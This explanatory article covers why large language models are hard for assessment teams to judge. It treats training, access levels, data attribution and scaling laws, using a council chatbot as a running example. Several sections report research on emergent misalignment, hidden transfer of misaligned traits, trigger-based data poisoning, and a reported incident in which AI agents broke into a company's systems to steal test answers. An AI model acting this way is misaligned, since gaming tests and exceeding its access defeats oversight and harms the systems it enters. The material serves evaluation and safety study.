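# Why large language models are hard for assessment teams to evaluate

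## What an assessment team is asked to judge

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a small piece at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do many products that companies and public bodies buy to answer enquiries, summarise files or write code. Before such a product goes into use, an assessment team has to judge whether it is safe, fair and fit for the job. The team may work for the developer, a buyer, a regulator or an independent body. Most assessors know much less about the model than its developer does, and even the developer cannot yet predict from its training data and design how it will behave.

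### How developers make a model

A model's weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, determine what output it produces for a given input. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

The longest stage is pretraining, which uses enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, this produces a base model, which only continues text. Someone who types in a question may get more questions back instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as generally not yet suited to practical use.

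Post-training turns the base model into one that answers requests. Developers first train it on examples of requests paired with good replies. People then compare replies, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Next, the model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as maths problems or code, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between these methods and rounds of testing until the results meet their specification.

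Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few models with a complete public record. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and general knowledge, then on long documents, and finally post-training on examples, preferences and checkable tasks. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, the base stages lasted about 47 days and post-training about nine. The part of training that gives an assistant much of its manner therefore comes late and is short enough for a developer to repeat. Commercial developers keep fine-tuning models after release. They also publish far less than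 the Allen Institute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most of the advanced models.

### The model and the system in use

Almost everyone uses a language model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The same model can also be part of very different systems. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about official guidance, runs on the same model as Anthropic's Claude chatbot, according to the page *About GOV.UK Chat*.

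That product is a convenient one to take apart, because its makers have published how it works. DSIT, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, put out a detailed public record in October 2025, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) fills in the engineering. A question passes through roughly these steps:

1. Pattern-matching software looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one.
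2. The language model sorts the question (a greeting, a request for advice, a real question about guidance) and selects a way of responding from a fixed set. A filter blocks inappropriate questions.
3. A search compares the question with about 700,000 passages from some 100,000 GOV.UK pages and fetches those closest in meaning, with a preference for current and relevant types of document.
4. The language model receives the passages, the question and a system prompt, meaning standing instructions from the product's makers. These tell it to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. It writes a draft.
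5. A further pass through a language model checks the draft for tone, quality and advice that the product should not give. If the draft passes, the user sees it, with links to the source pages.

The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and did no training of its own. Everything that makes GOV.UK Chat different from Claude lies outside the model's weights, so testing the model alone covers only part of the product. A wrong answer may come from the model, but equally from a missing page, a search that fetched the wrong passage or a badly worded instruction.

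Other systems give the model tools to browse the web, query a database or fill in a form. A mistake in such a system can change a record as well as mislead a reader.

### Four kinds of assessment

People often use "assessment", "evaluation" and "audit" as synonyms. The words cover at least four different jobs, which are easiest to tell apart by the question each one answers.

| Kind | Question | Who usually performs it |
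|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Whom could this use of AI help or harm, and how? | The organisation that plans to use the system |
| Capability or safety evaluation | What can the model or system do, and what does it do under test? | The developer's own staff, sometimes outside evaluators; for a finished product, the team that built or bought it |
| Audit against a standard | Does the organisation or system meet a written set of criteria? | Internal auditors or an outside assurance firm |
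| Legal conformity assessment | Does the product meet the law's conditions for going on the market? | The provider, for some products together with an outside body |

An impact assessment concerns how a model is used more than the model itself. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 38 distinct methods by 2021 and finds no consensus on what an assessment should contain. The EU's AI Act does set some of the content for public bodies, which must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy a high-risk system. The assessment has to cover the groups affected, the risks of harm, human oversight and the plan for managing the risks. Much of this requires knowledge of people and institutions, and a lawyer or a service manager can do a good deal of it without knowing how a model works.

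Evaluations of the most capable models often test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and companies increasingly bring in outsiders to run some of these tests before release. The outsiders work quickly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A buyer who wants a model for ordinary office work will find little about that use in the results of such tests.

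What an audit covers depends on its criteria. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) separates a compliance audit, which reviews whether an organisation follows its policies and the applicable rules, from a bias audit, which looks for unfair bias in a system's inputs and outputs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) also includes inspections by regulators over time and studies of a system's wider social effects. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that often comes up in procurement, concerns how an organisation manages its AI, so a supplier can hold a valid certificate while one of its chatbots gives wrong answers. The market for outside auditors is also immature, and DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among its problems.

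Conformity assessment takes place before a product enters the market. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* defines it to include testing, inspection and certification. The AI Act will require it for high-risk systems, but an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Systems lawfully on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, in which case the full duties apply, including conformity assessment, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems that public authorities use lose the exemption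 in August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### Levels of access

What a team can find out depends on what it can reach. The usual vocabulary comes from software testing, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapted it to AI:

- Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, for example the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
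- White-box access means being able to inspect or alter the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular input. It includes the ability to train the model further.
- Outside-the-box access concerns everything around the model: training data, code, documents, logs, the developer's own test results and the staff who can explain them.

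The first three kinds of access form a scale. Outside-the-box access is separate, and a team can have plenty of it without seeing the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues similarly distinguish access to the model from information about it, and add time as a third element, since a team with full access for three days may still achieve little. Information also has to be true, so *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats verification, the ability to check what a developer claims, as distinct from access.

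The meaning of "grey-box" varies, so the term needs care in a contract. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for an organisation that deploys another company's model and has the prompts, documents and logs, but not the weights or training data. Casper and colleagues would describe the same organisation as having black-box access to the model and some outside-the-box access to the system. Their terms are more useful to a buyer because they separate what the buyer knows about its own product from what it knows about the underlying model.

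### A council buys a chatbot

In this invented example, a city council buys a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. A software vendor has built it on a commercial model and supplied it with the council's guidance pages. The council's assessment team consists of a lawyer, a privacy officer, a procurement officer, an IT manager and the head of the housing benefit service. They can type in questions and read the answers. The contract determines whether they can also see the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the logs. They must answer four questions before launch.

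An assessment team is asked whether a system is accurate. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service divided quality into six criteria, including whether an answer sticks to the retrieved guidance, whether its facts are right, whether it is complete, and whether the product performs consistently. An answer can meet one criterion and fail another. If a guidance page still shows last year's income limit, the chatbot can repeat it faithfully and be wrong. It can also state the right limit but leave out the deadline for claiming, and a resident who misses the deadline could lose a month's money.

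An assessment team is asked to judge whether the model treats groups alike. A resident who writes in halting English or mentions a disability should be told the same rules as anyone else. To check this, the team needs answers it can compare and must decide beforehand which groups and which differences matter.

An assessment team is asked to judge whether the system leaks personal data. Such data can enter through what residents type, the council's documents and the text the developer used to train the model. The makers of GOV.UK Chat remove whole documents that are likely to contain personal data, screen questions for common formats and, according to DSIT, keep questions and answers for 12 months. A screen for email addresses will not catch a sentence about a neighbour's illness. DSIT relies on a check of the finished answer to catch what the screen misses, and thinks this check is "very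 likely" to detect personal data. The council's privacy officer would want the check tested.

An assessment team is asked to judge whether a system will still behave the same way after an update. GOV.UK Chat began on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the October 2025 record, was available on Anthropic's own platforms until 15 June 2026. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice of a retirement and advises customers to test their applications on the replacement well before the date. Amazon, whose cloud service hosts the model for GOV.UK Chat, sets its own retirement schedule. The council's chatbot could also change without notice if the vendor rewrites the system prompt or a colleague edits a guidance page.

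If the city is in the EU, the lawyer also has to determine the chatbot's legal category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss, under point 5(a), systems used to evaluate a person's eligibility for essential public benefits and to grant or deny those benefits. A chatbot that explains the general rules probably isn't covered by that point. One that asks for a resident's rent and income and then tells them whether they qualify is much closer to being covered.

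### A shallow assessment

An assessment is shallow when its evidence does not support the team's conclusion. Length matters little, since even a one-page note can be sound if its evidence supports its conclusions.

Suppose the vendor's brochure quotes a score of 86% on MMLU, and the council's team files it as proof that the chatbot gives correct benefit advice. MMLU is a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) made up of multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects, from law to physics. The score may be genuine, but it does not prove that the advice is correct, because it describes one version of the model alone, without the council's guidance pages, system prompt or filters. The test also offers four answers to choose from, whereas residents ask in their own words and need a complete reply, and it does not cover this council's housing benefit rules.

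One score is an incomplete measure even of general knowledge. The larger Olmo 3.1 reasoning model scores 86.4 on MMLU and 30.9 on PopQA, which asks for facts about people and things, many of them obscure. Ettinger and colleagues report both as measures of knowledge, and a vendor could publish only the higher one. The council could reasonably use the MMLU score to drop a weak model from a shortlist. To judge benefit advice, it needs someone who knows the rules to check the chatbot's own answers to questions that residents ask.

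The makers of GOV.UK Chat took this approach. They wrote sets of user questions with ideal answers, had subject experts read the chatbot's output, and brought in the AI Security Institute to try to make it misbehave. Civil Service World reports that the Government Digital Service puts the chatbot's accuracy in its tests at 90%. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the other 10% could do, and it applies only to GOV.UK Chat and its guidance. If the vendor quoted it to the council because both chatbots use the same model, and the assessment team filed that too, the assessment would be just as shallow as before.

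## Why training data does not reveal how a model will behave

Suppose the council's chatbot gives a resident the wrong income limit for housing benefit. The head of the service will want to know which data caused the answer. If the logs show no fault in the guidance pages, the search or the system prompt, the problem probably lies in the model. The team would then need to examine the model's training data, which the council cannot see and which is too large for any team to read in full.

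Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a given output. They are improving, but recent tests show that they often miss the examples that mattered. Reading the data beforehand to predict behaviour is no more reliable. Researchers have trained models on data that looked harmless, or flawed in one narrow way, and the models behaved in ways that a careful reader of the data would not have expected.

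### What it means for data to cause an answer

The effect of a training example is defined as the difference between the outputs of a model trained on all the data and those of a model trained from scratch without that example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) uses this definition and adds that retraining for each example usually takes too much computing to be feasible.

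The definition does not depend on the example's content. A document can contain the chatbot's answer word for word and still have no effect on that answer, because the model would have learned the same thing from other documents.

Measuring the effect of training examples directly takes one training run per example. For the larger Olmo 3 model, testing a single web page would require repeating about 47 days of training on the same machines. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are partly random, and two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. To separate the page's effect from this noise, a developer would have to repeat the runs with and without it many times.

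*LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 training examples. For each of 50 random seeds, the experiment trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example left out. The model was GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a current commercial model.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions are a shortcut from the statistics of the 1970s. They start from the finished model and estimate how its weights would shift if one example, z, disappeared from a training set of n examples:

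**change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)**

- L is the loss, the number that training tries to make small. It is high when the model predicts an example badly.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. For every weight, it gives the rate at which the loss on z would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training on z pushes the weights against this gradient, so without z they move back along it.
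- 1/n is the share of z in the average loss. One example among a million exerts a millionth of the total push.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average loss over all the examples. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move away from their trained values. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns a push into a distance. Where the curve is steep, the other examples hold the weights in place and the push moves them only a little. Where it is nearly flat, the same push moves them a long way.

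To illustrate the formula, suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and training fits it to the values 1, 1 and 4 by minimising the average squared error. The best fit is their mean, 2. Without the 4, the best fit is 1, so the true change in θ is −1.

The loss on the 4 is (θ − 4)², so its gradient is 2(θ − 4), or −4 at θ = 2. The second derivative of a squared error is always 2, so H is 2 and its inverse is ½. The estimated change is ⅓ × ½ × (−4), or about −0.67, which is in the right direction but a third too small in size.

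The estimate falls short because the fit moves faster and faster as the 4 loses weight, while the formula assumes that it keeps moving at its initial speed until the 4 is gone. When the 4 counts for half as much as before, the fit is 1.6, but the formula gives 1.67. In this simple model, the estimated change is always (n − 1)/n times the true change, where n is the number of values, so with a million values the error would be one part in a million.

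Attribution methods score each training example by multiplying the estimated shift in the weights by the gradient of the loss on the answer. The highest-scoring examples are the supposed causes of that answer.

### From one weight to billions

The error in the toy case hardly matters for large models because they have so much data. But the formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, as it does with one weight and squared errors. A neural network's loss has flat stretches and places that curve downwards, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. Earlier work cited in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard repairs for these problems change what the formula estimates. The score then no longer approximates the effect of retraining without the example.

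The Hessian is also far too large. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 32 billion weights it would have about 10²¹ entries. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues were the first to get around this for large language models. They used a method called EK-FAC, which works layer by layer and replaces each layer's part of the table with a combination of much smaller tables. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, when Grosse's team looked through the results, they found that surface features of the text were more closely related to the scores than its meaning was. Other methods estimate the curvature from the gradients or leave it out, and many compress the gradients to save memory.

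Doubts about accuracy predate these methods. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites four studies from 2020 to 2024 that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. Until recently, though, nobody had checked the scores for language models' pretraining data against a known answer.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution methods by training small models twice, once on a full corpus and once without the sentences that should have taught a particular fact or point of grammar. If only the model trained on the full corpus had learned it, the removed sentences must have been responsible, and a good attribution method should find them. They then measured what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set. The best method scored 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" and 30% for reflexives like "The boy hurt himself". For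 facts, the best results were 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

Not all the other sentences were errors. "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn where to use "himself". But for facts, two thirds of the top ten sentences on Wikipedia named only half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both halves. An assessor would have trouble saying what the model learned from such a list.

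The facts were also hard to remove. The team deleted every Wikipedia sentence that named both halves of a fact and, for rarer names, sentences that named only one. On facts that Wikipedia had supported reasonably well, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some supporting sentences probably slipped through the filter, and a model can guess some facts from related ones or from which answers are common. In either case, no small set of documents was the source. These were small models of a single type, with one training run for each condition, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial models. The limited evidence from larger models is not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which the documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55% of cases.

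Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on made-up functions that always return the same value, so they knew that no other documents could have taught it the answers. When one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When 50 documents stated each fact in different words, TRAK found fewer than 10%, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. This is a serious weakness because real training data is full of repetition. When the researchers added irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question, TRAK found almost none of the right ones.

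Yu and colleagues also found one cause of this poor record and a partial fix. When a model already predicts a word with near certainty, the usual gradient for that word is close to zero. The few words that state the fact therefore contribute little, and averaging over the whole document dilutes them further. The researchers changed the loss used for the gradients and kept only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one example, the right document rose from rank 582 out of 1,000 to first. The new loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, which suggests that part of the poor record comes from implementation. Nobody has yet shown comparable accuracy for the pretraining data of a large commercial model.

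### Matching text and causes

Some tools search for training text that matches a model's output, without trying to determine whether that text caused the output. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds stretches of an Olmo model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. The user can then read the documents that contain them. The tool works only because Olmo's training data is public.

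Such a tool would be very useful to a privacy officer. If a chatbot prints somebody's phone number next to their name, a match shows that the training data contained both. A match for the wrong income limit would show much less. The tool might find an old forum post with the same figure, but the model could have picked the figure up from dozens of other pages, or put it together from pages that never state it. Finding no match would not rule out the training data as the source. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) likewise treats attribution as a search for causal influence, for which shared wording is no substitute.

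A simple text search sometimes finds the documents responsible for a model's behavior better than causal methods do. Yu and colleagues tested BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. It found the right documents more reliably than most of the causal methods because the invented functions had distinctive names. Sindlinger and colleagues found that BM25 was perfect on reflexives but worse than the best causal method on facts. A team with access to the training data would do well to start with a text search and treat the results as leads.

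### Narrow training with broad effects

Attribution starts from an output and works backwards to the training data. An assessor who receives a dataset before launch has the opposite task of predicting a model's behaviour from the data. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception to the reasonable expectation that a model will pick up roughly what its dataset contains.

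Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention. A security expert reading this data would have predicted that the model would write insecure code, and it did more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to a user who said they were bored. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% when the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

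In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. The broad misbehaviour did not appear. They suggest that the misbehaviour depends on the intention that the examples imply. A scan for security holes would give the same result for both datasets, so it could not show which one would cause the misbehaviour.

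They also showed that the misbehaviour can depend on a trigger. Some models behaved badly only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. Others did so more often when a question was formatted like the training examples, for instance when the user asked for the answer as Python code. A team that asked only ordinary questions could miss both patterns.

The evidence is limited because another language model graded the answers and the main test had only eight questions. The researchers say this test may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Weaker models hardly showed the effect. Most of the datasets in this research are at least partly synthetic, so it is unclear how often a company's ordinary records would produce the same effect.

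Within those limits, the finding has held up well. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* lists replications with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, in models from half a billion to 32 billion weights. The effect also appears in base models, so post-training for safety cannot be the whole cause. The leading explanation is that many kinds of bad behaviour share some internal mechanisms, which narrow training can strengthen as a whole. Interpretability researchers have found activation patterns that fit this account, including one they call a "toxic persona". In one later study, insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the training examples to produce the effect, and a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it.

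### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An expert could see that something was wrong with the examples in the insecure-code experiments, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which an expert could not.

Researchers told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Number lists from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The researchers call the effect subliminal learning.

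The method that passed on a preference for owls can also pass on harmful traits. In one experiment, the teacher had become broadly misaligned through training on insecure code. The filter also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with below 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher instead wrote out solutions to school maths problems, and the filter kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless, the student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

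Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the traits by reading the most common outputs and by asking a language model to detect such references. Neither method reliably found any. They also showed the number lists to a model as part of its prompt, without training it on them, and its preferences did not change. The number lists almost certainly did not carry the trait through meaning in the ordinary sense.

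The researchers explain this transfer with a proof about a teacher and student that start with the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step towards a trait. If the student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any subject, it cannot move away from the teacher's change and will almost always move partly in the same direction. Consistent with this, traits passed reliably only between models with the same starting point. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share one, passed traits to each other, whereas GPT-4.1 nano and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably do so. However, the proof covers a single small step and fine-tuning takes many, so it does not predict which traits will survive the whole process. In the experiments, preferences for some animals failed to transfer for reasons the researchers could not identify.

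*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific account. The instruction to love owls has nearly the same effect on the teacher as adding one fixed set of numbers, a steering vector, to its activations. Training on the teacher's outputs gives the student a similar vector. Removing that vector from the student eliminated more than half of the acquired preference. The account also explains some of the failures. When an animal's vector did not change the original model's preferences, the preference for that animal usually did not transfer to the student.

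The training method matters as much as the data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. Another student, which kept its original weights fixed and learned only a very small add-on called a rank-1 adapter, did so 87% of the time. The more restricted training made the hidden influence much stronger, though one might expect it to be safer, and companies often use adapters because they are cheap. An assessor with the complete dataset could not have known from it which of the two students would result.

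Researchers still disagree about what the effect requires. Blank and colleagues concluded that it needs a certain family of training algorithms, but Feng and colleagues got it with a simpler algorithm once they used enough data. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

In a related effect called phantom transfer, a bias passes through ordinary written answers and does cross from one model family to another. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes that none of the defences in the original experiments could reliably detect the bias in the dataset. Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and language models could often detect it, because the text kept faint traces of it. Careful reading may therefore catch some cases of phantom transfer, though it has so far failed with number lists.

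How much of this happens outside the laboratory is less certain. Developers routinely train models on text from other models, often from earlier versions with the same starting point. But in nearly all the experiments, researchers planted the trait on purpose, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that biases that arise naturally may transfer differently. The trait may be easier to find in the finished model than in the data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified it from the weights of nearly every student model they trained, but a team with black-box access could not use this method because it cannot see the weights.

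### A few documents among billions

Assessors can also misjudge a model from its training data because the part that matters is so small. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents, for example on public websites, in the hope that developers will collect them. The documents can train a model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger phrase and to act normally otherwise.

In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models of several sizes on data that included documents planted to teach the model a particular behaviour. The number of planted documents needed hardly grew with the size of the model. Because larger models are trained on more data, an attacker needs to control a smaller share of it as models grow. The experiments tested simple behaviours with a fixed trigger, and the result may not hold for subtler aims or for the largest commercial models.

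The finding mainly undermines sampling as a way for assessment teams to check training data. If an attacker has planted 500 documents in a training set of a billion, a team that reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing even one of them, and would also have to recognise it as an attack. A clean sample therefore doesn't show that the data contains nothing dangerous, though it can still support a statement about the data in general, such as the proportion of pages in Welsh.

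### What tracing a behaviour would take

If neither attribution scores nor reading the data is enough, an investigator has to combine access to the data with experiments on the model. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI systems, published a proposal for what this might involve. The proposal followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to steal the solutions to a test. According to the summary on METR's list of publications, the proposal covers the questions that outside investigations should answer, the access they might need and how to share the results.

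According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish what happened and where the behaviour came from. They would ask whether particular training runs rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. To find out, they would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use two methods that directly concern training data.

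One method is to run classifiers over the data. An investigator describes a behaviour, such as "the agent leaves its test environment to find the answers", and a language model checks each training record for it. An agent's records can include its own attempts at tasks during training and the rewards they earned. The investigator can then count how often similar behaviour occurred and use the rewards to see whether training encouraged it. This is much faster than reading the records and more flexible than a word search, but it finds only what somebody thought to describe. It would probably miss number lists generated by a misaligned teacher model.

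The other method is ablation, which means removing part of the data, training again and checking whether the behaviour goes away. It applies the counterfactual from the start of the section to a whole group of records at once, which avoids much of the problem with repeated facts, where removing any single document makes no difference. Ablation takes less computation if the suspect data belongs to post-training, the much shorter part of the process, although investigators would need several runs to allow for chance. Almost no one could run a full-scale ablation for behaviour that comes from pretraining, and a smaller model might not behave the same way.

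METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its August investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was much narrower.

The council's team will have none of this access. At best, the vendor will provide a short summary of the training data, covering the main types of source, the languages, the date collection stopped and the steps taken to remove personal data. This summary is still useful. If collection stopped before the latest change to the housing benefit rules, the model cannot have learned the new income limit in training, so the team knows that the guidance pages must supply it. If the summary lists little text in a language that many residents speak, the team should test that language more thoroughly. If it describes a filter for personal data, the privacy officer can ask what the filter removes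 and how anyone checked it.

The training data summary does not show whether the chatbot gives correct advice, treats groups alike or leaks personal data. If a vendor offers it as proof on any of these points, an assessment that accepts it will be shallow.

The council can learn more by asking about the training closest to its own product. It can ask whether the vendor fine-tuned the model and on what data, whether another model wrote any of the examples, and if so, which model and whether it shares a base model with the chatbot. A vendor can answer these questions even if it knows little about pretraining, and Cloud and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should examine where models and their data come from. If the vendor fine-tuned the model, the council should also ask for test results from before and after, on subjects unrelated to housing benefit, because in the insecure-code experiments,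 tests confined to coding would have missed the most harmful behaviour.

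## Why inspecting a model's design and weights does not explain it

If the training data can't account for the wrong income limit, the other place to look is the model itself. The council can't inspect it, but the developer has the weights and the code that runs them, and can record every activation that produces the answer. Even so, Anthropic introduces its research in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying that nobody really knows how large language models work internally.

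Inspecting a model could help an assessment team predict what it will do or explain an answer it has already given. Developers can predict a model's average error well, but its specific abilities much less well. Their explanations cover only fragments of what a model does.

### What the design fixes

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts:

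- Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it calculates how relevant every earlier token is and adds in a blend of information from them. In "The tenant told the council that she had moved", this is how information about the tenant can reach "she".
- The feed-forward part handles each token separately, using thousands of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation, and researchers say that a neuron fires when this number is well away from zero.

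Each layer adds its results to the token's list, and the next layer works on the updated list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion weights, and it represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. An engineer can use these figures to calculate how much memory the model needs and how much computation each token takes. The design also sets some limits on behaviour. GPT-3 can process at most 2,048 tokens at once, and its 96 layers limit how many consecutive steps it can carry out before producing each token. A model can get more steps by writing out its working, because each token it writes requires another pass through all the layers.

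Design limits, such as how much text a model can take in, are worth asking a vendor about. If a chatbot can take in 8,000 tokens and the council's guidance is 50,000 tokens long, its answers depend on the search that selects which passages it sees. But models with the same design can behave very differently if their weights differ. GPT-3 would produce gibberish if its weights were random. GPT-4o gave harmful answers after further training on insecure code, which changed only its weights.

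A developer who has a model's design and weights can run the model to see how it responds to a request, but each run tests only one wording of one request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of 20 tokens. To show that none of them produces a particular error, such as a wrong income limit, the developer would need a mathematical proof about the weights. Researchers can produce such proofs only for much smaller networks or much simpler properties.

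### Forecasting the average error

Before training a large model, a developer can forecast its average loss from a series of small ones. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this scaling law to the results:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

- L is the average loss on new text of the same kind. For each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
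- N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, α and β are constants that determine how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The formula accounts for computing power through N and D, because training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can therefore use the formula to decide how to divide it between a larger model and more data.

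For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right next token. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data, found a mistake in the fit and published rather different constants, but their version gives a similar loss of 1.97 for a model of this size.

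A model's average loss doesn't determine how good it is at any particular skill, because the average covers every kind of token. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on multi-step arithmetic, and a model improves from giving those tokens a probability of 1% to giving them 99%. Its average loss falls by only ln(99)/10,000, or about 0.0005. The two versions of the formula differ by about 60 times that amount.

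The formula is even less informative about a model's tendencies, such as whether it flatters users or admits ignorance. A model with a low loss on internet text is good at continuing both flattery and honest criticism, and post-training largely determines which one a user gets.

### Forecasting particular abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent. If they are right, tests on a small model may not predict what a larger one can do.

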